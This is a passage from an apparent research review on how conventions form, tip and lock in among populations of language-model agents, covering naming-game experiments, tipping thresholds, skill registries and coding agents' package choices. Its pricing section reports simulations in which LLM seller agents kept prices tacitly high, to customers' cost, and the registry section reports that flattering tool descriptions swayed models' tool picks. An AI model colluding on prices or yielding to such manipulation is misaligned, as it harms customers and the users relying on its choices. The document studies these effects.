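De Nobili and colleagues worked out when a population has to settle on one word. They used the classical game but let a language model decide whether the listener accepts the speaker's word. If it does, both agents delete their other words. If not, the listener adds the word to its list. The agents receive no points. Two probabilities describe the listener:

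- π is the chance that it accepts a word already on its list.
- φ is the chance that it accepts a word that is not on its list.

In the classical game, π = 1 and φ = 0.

With two words, A and B, each agent has only A, only B, or both. Let u be the share of agents with only A minus the share with only B, and let z be the share with both. In a very large population,

du/dt = (z/2)(3π − 2φ − 1)u

If 3π − 2φ − 1 is positive, any lead grows, so whichever word gets ahead takes over. If it is negative, leads shrink and the population stays mixed. For a lead to grow, listeners that never accept unfamiliar words must accept familiar ones more than a third of the time, and listeners that accept half of unfamiliar words must accept more than two thirds of familiar ones.

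Mistral 7B behaved almost like the classical listener. Phi-3 14B hardly ever accepted unfamiliar words, but also rejected 25% to 70% of familiar ones, depending on the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. Llama 3.1 8B accepted many unfamiliar words at high temperatures. With π around 0.55 and φ initially around 0.5, the expression is about −0.35, and agreement developed slowly until φ fell.

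At the highest temperature, Phi-3's π of about 0.30 was below the threshold of a third, yet its populations still agreed on one word. De Nobili and colleagues suggest that 150 agents, their largest group, may be too few for the threshold to show. The measured values may also depend heavily on the prompt, which asked "Do we add w to the list?", where w was the speaker's word. If the word is already on the list, the literal answer is no, but in the simulation the two agents could agree only if the answer was yes.

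### Who meets whom

In most of the naming-game experiments above, any two agents could meet. Real agents are more likely to deal with the same few partners. Passaro and colleagues used the choice probabilities that Flint and colleagues had recorded to simulate between 1,000 and 100,000 agents on networks where each agent played only its neighbours.

In 42 combinations of model and word pair, every population reached agreement, whatever the network. In 40 of these, the same word usually won on every network. In the other two, both with GPT-4o, the usual winner depended on the network. One of these was the choice between "she" and "he". When any two agents could meet, "she" won 95% of runs with 1,000 agents and all runs with more. When each agent had four fixed partners, "he" won 71% of runs with 1,000 agents, 95% with 10,000 and all of them with 100,000. The reversal became more reliable in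 larger groups, so it wasn't due to chance.

Having few partners usually slowed agreement, by up to 12 times for QwQ. But it let Llama populations agree on "old" or "young", which they never did when everyone could meet. When the simulation reshuffled partners before every game, the Llama populations again failed to agree.

Small networks can also split into neighbourhoods with different conventions. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert ran 432 games with 16 agents, each with three fixed partners, on eight networks. Four of the networks mixed well, and four had separate clusters or a few agents in central positions. They also varied how many past games an agent remembered. The table shows how many interactions it took for the number of conventions in use to settle:

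| Network | Memory of 2 games | Memory of 10 games |
|---|---|---|
| Well mixed | 419 | 615 |
| Clustered or centralised | 926 | 190 |

When agents had a long memory, neighbourhoods in the clustered and centralised networks soon became fixed on their own letters, so several conventions remained in use. Agents still matched in 89% of games near the end, because they mostly played others in their own neighbourhood. A letter used by half the population could therefore be contested everywhere or firmly established in half the neighbourhoods.

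### How many agents it takes to overturn a convention

Flint Ashery and colleagues also tested how large a committed minority must be to overturn an established convention. Committed agents always use the other word. Everyone began with a memory of only successful games with one word, and the researchers then added committed agents until the rest switched. The number required depended on both the model and the word. In one Llama 3 population, 2% was enough to overturn the disfavoured word, equivalent to one agent in a group of 48. At the other extreme, overturning the favoured word in a Llama 2 population took a majority of 67%.

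In an experiment with people, groups switched when the committed minority made up between 21% and 25% of the group. Bin Tareaf found no language model with a threshold in that range. Of the seven models for which a threshold could be estimated, two switched at 20% and five needed 30% or more. Two others did not switch even at 40%. The comparison is rough because each model's figure is the smallest minority tested that succeeded at least half the time, so the true threshold may be lower, and because the human range comes from a single experiment.

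Passaro and colleagues measured thresholds more finely, with 10,000 agents and the committed ones placed at random. These are the medians across word pairs, leaving out the cases where the convention collapsed unaided:

| Model | Disfavoured word, anyone can meet | Disfavoured word, four fixed partners | Favoured word, anyone can meet | Favoured word, four fixed partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10% | 5% | 17% | 12% |
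| Phi-4 | 26% | 10% | 29% | 13% |
| QwQ 32B | 23% | 7% | 44% | 42% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.2% | 0.3% | 24% | 31% |

For GPT-4o and Phi-4, conventions were easier to overturn when agents had only a few fixed partners, but Llama's favoured words became harder to overturn. Testing in a population where everyone can meet would therefore make the GPT-4o and Phi-4 conventions look more secure than they are.

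The position of the committed agents mattered even more. In a network where a few agents had many partners and most had few, the median threshold was 3% when the committed agents had the most partners, 16% when they were placed at random, and 35% when they had the fewest partners. A small number of well-connected agents, such as those that hand out work to many others, could therefore break a bad convention or impose one.

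## Lock-in: how long a population stays in a convention

A committed minority can deliberately overturn a convention, but a population can also leave one by chance if enough agents deviate at about the same time. A convention is locked in, rather than just slow to change, if this chance exit would take long enough.

### From equilibrium to lock-in

Four terms are easy to run together here:

- An *equilibrium*, such as the 40% mixture in the format game, may not survive even a slight disturbance.
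- A *stable equilibrium* recovers from small disturbances, but the equations that establish this usually leave out chance.
- A *long-lived state* is what a stable equilibrium becomes when the population is finite and agents sometimes deviate at random. Sooner or later enough of them deviate together to pass the tipping point. Physicists call such a state metastable.
- In *lock-in*, the original cause of the choice has gone, but chance will not end the state within any period that matters. Only a coordinated effort or a change in conditions will.

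Whether a long-lived state counts as lock-in is a matter of degree and depends on the period in question. A state that lasts a month on average locks in a system that runs for a week, but not one that runs for years. De Marzo and colleagues say metastable states "persist indefinitely". That is true in their equations for very large populations, but for a group of 50 agents, how long a state lasts has to be calculated.

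### Leaving by chance

With k = 2 and h = 0.1, the response curve has its tipping point at 40% A. The population is at 3.5% A, the state the agents' bias disfavours, and one randomly chosen agent reconsiders at each step. If A reaches 20%, the next agent to reconsider is a B user 80% of the time and then picks A with a chance of 12%, so A gains a user in about 9.5% of steps and loses one in about 17.6%. To get from there to 40%, A has to make a net gain over many steps, even though it is more likely to lose a user than to gain one at each.

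At margin m, the logarithm of the ratio between the chance of losing a user and the chance of gaining one is

2[artanh m − k(m + h)]

One switch changes the margin by 2/N in a population of N agents. Adding up the logarithms from the resting margin m₀ to the tipping point m₁ therefore gives approximately N × D, where D is the area under artanh m − k(m + h) between those two margins. The area has an exact formula:

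D = F(m₁) − F(m₀)

F(m) = ((1 + m)/2) ln((1 + m)/2) + ((1 − m)/2) ln((1 − m)/2) − km²/2 − khm

The expected wait is proportional to e^(ND). F is −0.8306 at m₀ = −0.930 and −0.6730 at m₁ = −0.203, so D is about 0.158. In *Glauber dynamics on the Erdős-Rényi random graph*, den Hollander and Jovanovski (2019) state a theorem with the same exponent for a standard model of magnets. Their updating rule differs slightly, which affects only the constant in front.

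The next table keeps h at 0.1 and varies k:

| k | Share of A in the disfavoured state | D | e^(ND) for 50 agents | e^(ND) for 500 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 12% | 0.0163 | 2.3 | 3,500 |
| 2 | 3.5% | 0.1576 | 2,600 | 1.7 × 10³⁴ |
| 3 | 0.5% | 0.5340 | 4 × 10¹¹ | 10¹¹⁶ |

Multiplying these factors by a constant of very roughly 10 to 20 gives the time in rounds, where each agent reconsiders once per round on average. If agents reconsidered once an hour, 50 agents with k = 2 would stay in the disfavoured state for a few years, and 500 agents would stay for more than 10³⁰ years. With k = 1.5, 50 agents would leave after about two days, even though the state is stable according to the equation.

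Multiplying the number of agents by ten raises the exponential factor to the tenth power, so if a small group in an experiment drifts back to its favoured option, that is weak evidence that a large group would. It is safer to infer that a small group would drift back because a large one did, provided that k and h stay about the same.

However, the exponent depends on the number of independent decisions. Agents that share a model or read the same message may deviate together, so a thousand of them could behave like a much smaller group.

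Den Hollander and Jovanovski note that, in large populations, the wait to leave a state follows an exponential distribution, so the chance of leaving in the next round doesn't depend on how long the state has already lasted. About one population in ten leaves within the first tenth of the average wait. *Metastable states, quasi-stationary distributions and soft measures* (2011) proves a similar result for a wide class of random processes and separates three time scales. A population settles into one of the two states quickly, leaves the less favoured one after a long time, and comes back to it only after a still longer time.

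The format game's poor state at s = 3, with 7% of agents on A, is less secure than it looked. The same calculation with a = 2/3 and b = 1 gives a D of only 0.0049, so a population of 500 would leave the poor state after several hundred rounds, while one of 5,000 would stay for over a trillion. Agents that choose in proportion to attractiveness deviate often, so their choices even out only in a large population.

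Populations with the same resting states can differ in how long they stay in a convention. For this rule, D is proportional to 1 − a. A population with a = 5/6 and b = 1/2 has the same sensitivity of 3 and the same three resting states, but half the D. With 5,000 agents, its expected wait is shorter by a factor of about 100,000.

### The very long run

If chance can take a population out of either convention, the population will eventually visit both, and its starting point will stop mattering. With k = 2 and h = 0.1, D is about 0.54 for leaving the favoured convention and 0.158 for leaving the other. Over a long enough period, a population of 50 agents would therefore spend about 200 million times as long in the favoured convention as in the other.

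Two economics papers from 1993, *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Kandori, Mailath and Rob) and *The Evolution of Conventions* (Young), developed the general form of this idea. They study agents that nearly always respond sensibly to what others have been doing but occasionally make a mistake. As mistakes become rare, the population typically spends almost all of its time in one convention, which Young calls stochastically stable.

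It is the convention that takes more simultaneous mistakes to leave than to reach, which need not be the one that pays best. Weidenholzer (2010), in *Coordination Games and Local Interactions*, uses a game that can be read as a choice between a plain format and a rich one:

| Own format | Payoff if the partner uses plain | Payoff if the partner uses rich |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 3 | 2 |
| Rich | 0 | 4 |

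All agents would prefer that everyone used the rich format, but the plain format is the better choice for an agent as soon as 40% of the others use it. With 101 agents, 40 mistakes are enough to move the population from rich to plain, while 60 are needed to move it back. If each agent errs with probability ε, the move to plain has a probability on the order of ε⁴⁰ and the move back on the order of ε⁶⁰. As ε shrinks, the population spends nearly all its time on the plain format, where each agent earns 3 instead of the 4 it would earn if all used the rich one.

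Game theorists call the plain format *risk-dominant* because an agent that thinks its partner is equally likely to use either format expects a payoff of 2.5 from plain and 2 from rich. In the original format game, a mismatch gives both sides the same payoff, so the higher-payoff format, A, is also risk-dominant.

In large groups where anyone can meet anyone, the population will not in practice reach the convention that the theory predicts for the very long run. If every agent reconsiders each round and errs 1% of the time, the chance that at least 40 of 101 agents err in the same round is about 1 in 10⁵². Even at an error rate of 10%, it is about 4 in 10¹⁵.

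Which convention the population ends up in also depends on assumptions that may not hold for language models. Weidenholzer reviews an objection by Bergin and Lipman, who let the error rate differ between conventions. Suppose that agents err with probability ε when everyone uses plain but only ε² when everyone uses rich, perhaps because they experiment less when things go well. Then the probability of leaving rich is on the order of ε⁸⁰, so rich becomes the favoured convention. Language models do deviate at different rates in different states. On the response curve above, an agent goes against the majority 3.5% of the time in the disfavoured state and 1.3% of the time in the favoured one.

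Kim and Wong found that adding a useless third option can also reverse the prediction. For example, a third format might harm plain users who encounter it far more than it harms rich users. If one agent tries that format by mistake, rich may become every other agent's best reply, so a single mistake can have the effect that would otherwise take 60.

Lock-in also depends on whom agents copy and whether they can move between groups. Robson and Vega-Redondo showed that a population settles on the higher-payoff convention in the long run when agents meet at random and copy whoever got the highest payoff. This can also happen when agents can move between groups, because they leave the groups that use the lower-payoff convention. If some agents can't move, both conventions may survive, with those agents stuck in the worse one.

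### Neighbours can shorten the wait

*Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination* (Ellison, 1993) showed that the wait can be much shorter when agents interact only with a few neighbours. In one example, the agents are arranged in a circle, and each interacts with the two nearest agents on each side. If two adjacent agents switch from rich to plain by mistake, the agents next to them have two plain neighbours out of four. That is above the 40% threshold, so they switch too, and the plain format can spread around the whole circle.

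It takes two mistakes to move the population to the worse-paying convention, however large the circle is. With global interaction, it takes mistakes by 40% of the population. Ellison concluded that history largely determines the outcome in large populations where anyone can meet anyone, while evolutionary forces may determine it when agents interact with small sets of neighbours. In this example, the population reaches the worse-paying convention sooner when agents interact only with neighbours.

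Montanari and Saberi (2008) proved in *Convergence to Equilibrium in Local Interaction Games and Ising Models* that how long a population takes to switch to the favoured option depends on the layout of the network, not just on how few neighbours each agent has. On a circle or a grid, a cluster of agents using the favoured option has links to outsiders only at its edge, and once it passes a certain size it tends to keep growing. In a random network where every agent has the same small number of partners, a cluster has links to outsiders nearly everywhere, so the wait again grows exponentially with the population unless the favoured option has a large enough advantage.

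A few long-distance links can have the same effect. Montanari and Saberi added random links to a grid and found that the wait was exponential when long links were common enough. When most of the added links were short, the new convention could spread through most of the network before small, tightly connected groups held it up.

These results assume that one convention has an advantage. In the naming game, all the letters earned the same reward, which may help explain why clustered networks kept several in use instead of spreading one. A committed minority also changes the problem, because its members don't switch back. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (Shymanski, Springer and Sen, 2026) simulated such a minority whose members could also move around. The minority won in many of the set-ups if it had enough time, so the useful measure was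 how long it took.

### When is lock-in a mistake?

The QWERTY keyboard is the best-known example of lock-in, although economists still disagree about whether it qualifies. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, Paul David (1985) argued that typists learned QWERTY because offices had it, and offices bought it because typists knew it. The rival Dvorak layout never displaced it, although US Navy trials in the 1940s suggested that retraining a typist would pay for itself within ten days of work.

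W. Brian Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) gave the idea a mathematical form. Newcomers arrive in random order and choose between two technologies, each of which becomes more valuable as more people adopt it. Suppose half the newcomers would gain 2 more from A, the other half would gain 2 more from B, and every earlier adopter adds 0.1 to a technology's value. Once one technology is more than 20 adopters ahead, every later newcomer chooses it. On average, this happens after 441 newcomers. The winner may be the technology that would have improved less with use. Nobody in this model reconsiders, so chance can never undo the result.

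Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed both the example and the conclusion. In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), they argued that the Navy trials were badly designed and that Dvorak himself may have been involved in them. They preferred a government test from 1956, which found no benefit in retraining typists. In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), they distinguished three situations in which history decides the outcome:

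- The outcome is as good as the alternatives. Driving on the left instead of the right is an example.
- The outcome is worse, but nobody could have known this at the time, and changing it now would cost more than it is worth. People may regret it, but it isn't an economic error.
- The outcome is worse, and people could have known this and arranged something better at an acceptable cost. This is a *remediable* error.

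Liebowitz and Margolis thought that remediable errors were rare, because anyone who can correct one can usually profit from doing so. The owner of a better technology, for instance, can subsidise its first users and charge later ones. This argument is good when somebody owns the alternative, but weaker for an open file format, because whoever pays for the change can't easily collect from those who benefit.

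Under their distinction, two claims about AI agents need different evidence. To call a convention locked in, one has to show that another state is stable under present conditions, that the original cause of the choice has gone, and that chance is unlikely to end the convention in the period of interest. The convention need not be worse than the alternative. To call it a remediable error, one also has to show that the alternative is better by more than the full cost of changing, and that someone could find this out and organise the change.

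By this standard, the opinion experiments come close to showing lock-in for some models and questions. The populations kept their new majority after the agents that had imposed it were gone, but the runs were too short to measure how long it would last. The experiments weren't designed to show a remediable error, since no payoff made one opinion better than the other.

### The share that must move and the cost of moving it

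The tipping point gives the number of agents that must change, but not what the change costs. In the format game with s = 3, the population rests at 7% A, tips at 24% and then climbs to 98%. Out of 100 agents, about 17 have to move from B to A, and roughly 74 more then follow without being pushed. (Assume that the 100 agents represent a population large enough for chance not to move it.)

Suppose each agent has one meeting per round. When the share of A reaches 24%, an agent that has switched from B to A earns 1.71 per round, down from 2.86, so the 17 switchers together lose about 20 per round. The agents still on B lose about 0.33 each because they meet A more often. In total, the population earns about 41 less per round.

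The average payoff doesn't return to its old level until A reaches about 73%. At the end, the population earns about 115 more per round than at the start, or about 1.15 more per agent. The average loss during the change is never more than 0.54 per agent per round, so even if the transition took 1,000 rounds, the gain would make up for the losses within about 470 rounds after it ended.

That leaves out the cost of converting the agents. If rewriting an agent to use A cost nothing, staying with B would be a mistake that could be corrected, as long as someone could organise the first 17 agents to switch. A sponsor could compensate them for about 20 per round until the others followed. If each conversion cost 5,000, in the same units as the payoffs, recovering the cost of 91 conversions would take about 4,000 rounds. A system due to be replaced after 1,000 rounds would do better to keep B, even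 though it is the worse format.

The tipping point is 24% in both cases. A higher tipping point doesn't always make change harder. At s = 4, about 30 of every 100 agents have to switch, but if one company runs half of them and can change their format with a single setting, that may be easier than persuading 17 independent owners to go first.

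## What deployed agents could copy, and which conventions would do harm

In the experiments, researchers either showed agents what others had chosen or rewarded them for matching a partner. A deployed agent may not get that information or that reward. The copying model applies to deployed agents only if whoever chooses an option responds to how common it is. The model's payoff term matters only if whoever chooses also has some indication of how well the option works.

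Strategies could spread among deployed agents through at least six channels:

| Channel | What spreads | Who copies | Is popularity visible? | Is payoff visible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operators' set-ups | Models, prompts, settings | People and firms | For models, through download counts; seldom for prompts | Partly, through trials and benchmarks |
| Registries | Tools and written instructions | People, or agents that search for them | Often, as install counts | Rarely |
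| Coding agents' choices | Software packages | Agents working on someone's project | Not directly | Partly, through the project's tests |
| Forums for agents | Advice and instructions | Agents that read the posts | Yes, as votes | Only through other agents' reports |
| Shared memories | Notes on earlier jobs | Agents with access to the notes | Only if the notes record it | Only if the notes record results |
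| Training on existing output | Habits of earlier models | Developers, through their training data | As frequency in the data | Only if developers select for quality |

### Operators and registries

Operators, the people or firms that set up agents and choose the models they run on, have already converged on a few products. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) found that Claude, Codex, Cursor and Copilot together accounted for more than 80% of coding agent adoption. The paper describes an emerging winner-takes-all pattern but adds that it is still early to tell.

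Concentration doesn't show that operators copied each other, since four products could also lead because they work best. It also doesn't have to last. According to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), the top 100 developers of open models had over 90% of downloads on the Hugging Face platform before late 2022. Then the image generator Stable Diffusion came out, and models of its type went from under 1% of downloads to 20% in a year.

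The evidence of copying is much better for agent skills. A skill is a folder containing a file of written instructions, which an agent loads when it judges that they fit the task. *GitSkills* (Destefanis, Graziotin and colleagues, 2026) collected 3.8 million of these files from public GitHub repositories in July 2026. Only 1.88 million had distinct contents, so about half the files were exact duplicates. This understates the copying because people also edit what they copy, as *Latent Reuse in Agent Skills* (2026) points out.

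The duplicates alone can't explain why someone copied one skill and not another. Destefanis and colleagues leave open whether a few templates account for most of the copies, and whether skills spread by hand, through catalogues or through tools that set up new projects. A tool that put the same starter skill into every project could produce a huge number of copies even if nobody considered how popular the skill was.

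Vercel, a web-hosting company, runs a directory called skills.sh, which ranks skills by how often users have installed them, according to Vercel's *About skills.sh*. One of these skills helps agents find other skills and has 4.1 million installs, according to Claude Marketplaces' *Find Skills*, which reproduces the skill's text. That text tells the agent to look at the leaderboard before searching, to prefer skills with at least 1,000 installs and to be cautious about any with fewer than 100.

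This is an explicit instruction to use popularity-weighted imitation. Near the cut-offs, agents following it would respond to popularity more than proportionally, as in conformist copying. Above 1,000 installs, it doesn't specify how much more weight a skill with 100,000 should get than one with 2,000, so it doesn't imply a particular popularity exponent. Install counts also can't show how often agents follow the instruction or how often users accept the agents' recommendations.

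An agent that preferred skills with 1,000 or more downloads would pass over more than half of the listings on ClawHub, a registry of skills for an agent called OpenClaw. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) reports that ClawHub had 65,175 listings in June 2026, with a median of 515 downloads. The top 1% of listings had 21% of all downloads, and the top 10% had 47%. We would expect this concentration if users copied each other, but also if some skills were better or had been listed for longer.

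Someone choosing a skill on ClawHub can see how popular it is but has almost no evidence of how well it works. Seventy-eight percent of listings had no stars and no comments, and the site's three security scanners disagreed on 38% of the listings they all covered.

Agents often can't see how popular a tool is once it is installed. Many agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard. In *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, Li, Qiao and Gao (2026) gave five models a choice between tools that did the same job. The models saw each tool's name, description and list of inputs, but no user counts. When the researchers renamed an email tool's "to" field "recipient_id", a less common name, models picked it over an otherwise identical tool only 1% to 10% of the time. When they named the field "receiver", a word none of the requests used, models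 still picked the tool 35% to 51% of the time. The models were apparently judging whether the field suited an email address rather than how common its name was.

Popularity can still influence agents' choices through the order of a list. In *Advertising to Agents* (2026), one model picked the first of two identical tools more often than the second, by about 72 percentage points, while Claude picked the second more often. If a registry sorts its tools by installs, a model that tends to pick from the top of the list will tend to pick popular tools, even if the list doesn't show install counts. Empty praise in a tool's description also raised its share of picks by about 43 percentage points in both models. In one of them, praise raised the share of picks going to a tool that couldn't do the job from 16% to 51%.

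Download counts are a poor measure of strategy shares. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) could match only 3,854 of 19,388 MCP servers to download data and warns that downloads count installations rather than agents' tool calls.

### Packages chosen by coding agents

Coding agents regularly choose packages, which are ready-made software that a project can reuse. *The Impact of Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools on Build-vs-Buy Decisions* (2026) cites a study in which eight language models used popular packages such as NumPy unnecessarily in about 45% of cases. It argues that an agent that favours certain packages embeds them in many projects at once.

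Agents' tool choices can be very uniform. In Amplifying's *What Fable Actually Chooses*, a benchmark of Anthropic's Claude Fable, the model chose Stripe every time it named a payment service and GitHub Actions every time it named a tool for automated testing and release. But popularity doesn't explain every choice. In 13 of the benchmark's 20 categories, the winner depended on what other software the project used. The most common answer was to write custom code, which Ong and Vikati (2026) also found in *What Claude Code Actually Chooses* when they asked earlier models 2,430 open-ended questions.

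These agents couldn't see one another's choices. If copies of a single model all pick Stripe, they share a preference, which is closer to a custom than to a convention. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2025) examined 26,760 sets of changes that agents had proposed to software projects, and only 1.3% added a new package. Most of the time, an agent works with whatever the project already has, so an old choice can persist even if agents never copy one another.

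### Forums, shared memories and training data

Moltbook, a forum that opened in January 2026, lets AI agents post, comment and vote. In experiments by Hashemi and colleagues, agents' recommendations followed the counts they saw, and votes on Moltbook could have a similar effect. But an agent can vote for a post without acting on it. To show copying, researchers would need records of what agents did before and after reading a post, preferably with its score varied at random. Posts that become more alike are weak evidence, because agents that run on the same model tend to write alike anyway.

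A shared memory is a store of notes that several agents can read and add to. An agent might learn from it how others did a job and do the same. But agents that read the same notes can also behave alike without copying anybody, as an experiment in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) suggests. The agents worked in groups of nine, and all of them saw the same record. A group could complete eight jobs, but only if its members did not all make the same choice. The researchers gave some groups no number, some a single number for everyone, and some a different number for each agent:

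| Model | No number | Same number for all | Different numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sol | 6.00 jobs | 5.12 jobs | 7.25 jobs |
| Gemini | 5.04 jobs | 5.50 jobs | 7.25 jobs |

Different numbers helped because they gave otherwise identical agents a reason to choose differently, although a third model, Haiku, always chose the same option. Across all the Sol groups, 160 of 216 agents chose option A when the numbers were shared, and 158 of 216 did when they were individual. The choices were distributed differently among the groups, so someone who tracked only the overall share of A would have missed the difference.

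Training could carry habits from one generation of models to the next. If agents use a package often, it becomes more common in public code, and later models trained on that code may favour it more. Agents could write a large share of that code. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) cites a projection that one product, Claude Code, would write over 20% of all public code changes on GitHub by the end of 2026.

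It is harder to show that the loop is operating. In Amplifying's tests, custom code rose from 11% to 21% of picks over two generations of models, so a new generation can move away from earlier choices as well as reinforce them. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Chance, Persistent Advantage, and the Generative-AI Era in Open-Source Package Careers*, examined how much a developer's success with packages depends on a lasting personal advantage and found no detectable change when generative AI arrived. But they studied developers' careers, so they could have missed a shift towards particular packages.

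### Conventions that cost their own users

Some choices that coding agents make resemble everyone using B in the format game. *YUL* (2026) found that agents often ask for outdated versions of packages. *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (Singla, Çakar and colleagues, 2026) examined 117,062 changes to the packages that projects use. Agents picked versions with publicly known vulnerabilities 2.46% of the time. By the paper's measure, the net effect on security was −98 for agents' changes and +1,316 for people's.

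These are poor defaults, but they don't seem to be conventions. An agent that switches to a safer version usually benefits straight away, whatever other agents do. *YUL* presents a system that blocks outdated versions. It moved 39 of 42 runs with Claude Opus and 52 of 54 with DeepSeek to the latest release. No tipping point stood in the way, so each project could be fixed separately. (The latest release isn't always the best choice, since it can break code written for an older one.)

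A harmful convention is more likely where agents or products have to work together. Some skills are stored in folders that any agent can read and others in folders specific to one product, and Destefanis and colleagues list the share in each as an open question. A developer who switched folders when others didn't might lose compatibility, as in the format game. To show that the convention is harmful, one would have to show that the more common arrangement is worse and that developers stay with it for compatibility.

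### Conventions that cost outsiders

The standard example here is tacit price coordination: sellers keep prices high without ever agreeing to, and their customers pay for it.

Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, tested this in a simulated market where two sellers offer the same product and the cheaper one gets all the customers. If the sellers met only once, each would want to undercut the other until the price was close to cost. When they meet repeatedly, a seller may avoid cutting its price because it expects its rival to respond with a lower one. Theory then allows both high and low prices but doesn't predict which will occur.

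Most conventional pricing algorithms ended up near cost. With language models, the result depended on how the researchers set up the agents:

- Agents that saw the full price history, including their rival's prices, and set a new price every round could keep prices high when they faced each other.
- Agents that saw a summary of their own profits every 25 or 50 rounds, and answered with a range of prices and probabilities, moved towards the competitive price.

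An agent that sees its rival's prices can recognise a pattern of high prices and help to maintain it. If it sees only a summary of its own profits, it learns that a high price earned little and tries lower ones.

When the researchers paired agents with different set-ups, prices sometimes never settled. One agent set a high price and the other learned to charge slightly less. From time to time the first cut its price to win customers, then raised it again. Both prices could stay above cost throughout, so a test for steady prices alone could miss the harm.

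High prices also depended on the circumstances in other experiments. In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) repeated an earlier GPT-4 study with DeepSeek-V3.1. One of two prompts again led to higher prices than the other, though not as close to monopoly prices as in the original study. A warning in the prompt lowered prices but left them above the competitive level. Deducting expected damages from the agents' profits brought prices close to that level, and adding a competitor that priced at random lowered them further.

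Differences between sellers can also help customers. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), a patient agent reasoned that keeping its price at $1.65 would avoid a price war, while its opponent, which the researchers had told to maximise immediate profit, planned to undercut it. This difference in patience made high prices harder to sustain.

None of this yet shows lock-in. Showing it would require the same agents, under the same conditions, to keep prices high or low depending on where they started, but these experiments mostly changed the conditions. They also took place in simulated markets. Bichler and colleagues note that AI vendors already offer designs for agents that prepare price changes for a person to approve, but the existence of these designs isn't evidence of coordination in real markets.

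The popularity of high prices is also not why the agents keep prices high. But copying could matter when sellers choose their pricing software. Both of the set-ups listed above earned more than conventional algorithms when competing against them. Either could therefore spread if sellers copied whatever seemed profitable, but only one tends to keep prices high once every seller uses it.

### Social dilemmas

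In a social dilemma, each agent does better by choosing the harmful option, although all of them would be better off if none did. The bad outcome may then be the only stable one. A temporary push past the tipping point is enough to free a population locked into a bad convention when a better one is also stable. If the bad outcome is the only stable one, the population would start returning to it as soon as the push ended, so the incentives have to change.

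Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, simulated what might happen if users copied one another's AI assistants in such situations. They used three games, each lasting 20 rounds:

- In the public goods game, each player has one unit per round to keep or contribute. The game doubles all contributions and divides them equally among the players.
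- In the collective risk game, each player again keeps or contributes one unit. If at least half of them contribute, everyone receives two units. Otherwise the contributions are wasted.
- In the common pool game, players harvest from a shared stock that regrows. Each can take a modest amount or twice as much. If all of them take the larger amount in the first round, nothing is left to regrow.

The researchers asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to write strategies with either a Collective or a Selfish attitude, using words such as "altruistic" or "opportunistic". The model that wrote each strategy then turned it into a program. This produced 512 programs for each combination of model, attitude and game.

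The researchers then simulated a population of 512 users, each with one model and one attitude. In every generation, each user played at least four games in random groups of either 4 or 64, then compared its earnings with those of another user chosen at random. It copied that user's model and attitude half the time if they had earned the same, and up to 73% of the time if the other user had earned more. Occasionally a user changed its model or attitude at random. The researchers ran the simulation 100 times for each game and group size, with 2,000 generations in each run.

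This rule puts no extra weight on popularity, so it corresponds to a popularity exponent of 1.

The table shows averages over the last 100 generations. Welfare is 0% for the lowest total earnings possible in the game and 100% for the highest.

| Game | Group size | Welfare | Users with a Collective attitude | Most common choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 4 | 65% | 40% | Gemini, Selfish (27%) |
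| Collective risk | 4 | 57% | 18% | GPT, Selfish (38%) |
| Common pool | 4 | 91% | 56% | Gemini, Collective (43%) |
| Public goods | 64 | 4% | 11% | GPT, Selfish (65%) |
| Collective risk | 64 | 23% | 9% | GPT, Selfish (80%) |
| Common pool | 64 | 15% | 19% | Claude, Selfish (38%) |

In groups of 64, the Selfish attitude took over in all three games and welfare was low. In the collective risk game, welfare was 23%, close to the roughly 24% it would be if nobody ever contributed.

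Willis and colleagues think small groups did better because some of them happened to consist entirely of Collective users, who earned a lot and attracted imitators. Small groups also give players a stronger incentive to contribute, because a player gets back half of each unit contributed to the public good in a group of 4, but only about 3% in a group of 64. The experiment can't separate the effect of this incentive from that of group size itself.

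The attitude shares are only a rough guide to behaviour. When the researchers made users respond more strongly to earnings, the Collective share in the common pool game with groups of 4 fell from 56% to 12%, yet welfare rose from 91% to 94%. Most users had adopted Gemini's Selfish strategies, which preserve the stock well in small groups. Large groups did badly however strongly users responded. When users responded least strongly, large groups had Collective shares of 23% to 36%, but welfare was still only 19% to 26%.

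It is unclear whether the bad outcome is the only stable one, because the simulated users started with a mixture of models and attitudes. A direct test would start a population with nearly everyone Collective and see whether it stayed that way. For a single round, we can work out the answer. In the public goods game, contributing always loses money. The answer is less obvious in the collective risk game, because in a fixed group where exactly half contribute, nobody gains by changing.

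Random groups remove that possibility. Suppose a share x of the population contributes, and groups have four members. A player's contribution makes a difference only if exactly one of the other three contributes, which happens with probability 3x(1 − x)². This is at most 44%, so a contributor gives up 1 unit to gain at most 0.89 on average. Contributions therefore die out from any starting point.

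If everyone received three units instead of two, the same calculation would give two stable states, one with no contributors and one with about 55% contributing, and a tipping point at about 16%. So a moderate change in the benefit can turn a dilemma into a case where lock-in is possible. These figures are only a guide, because the simulated strategies also react to earlier rounds.

Conformist copying could have a similar effect, as it did in Chiba-Okabe and Plotkin's simulations of helping. If real users favour popular assistants more than in proportion to their popularity, results from a rule without that preference may not apply to them. Willis and colleagues' simulation also leaves out brand loyalty and the cost of switching, and it assumes that users know how well others are doing.

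### Separate agents sharing a resource

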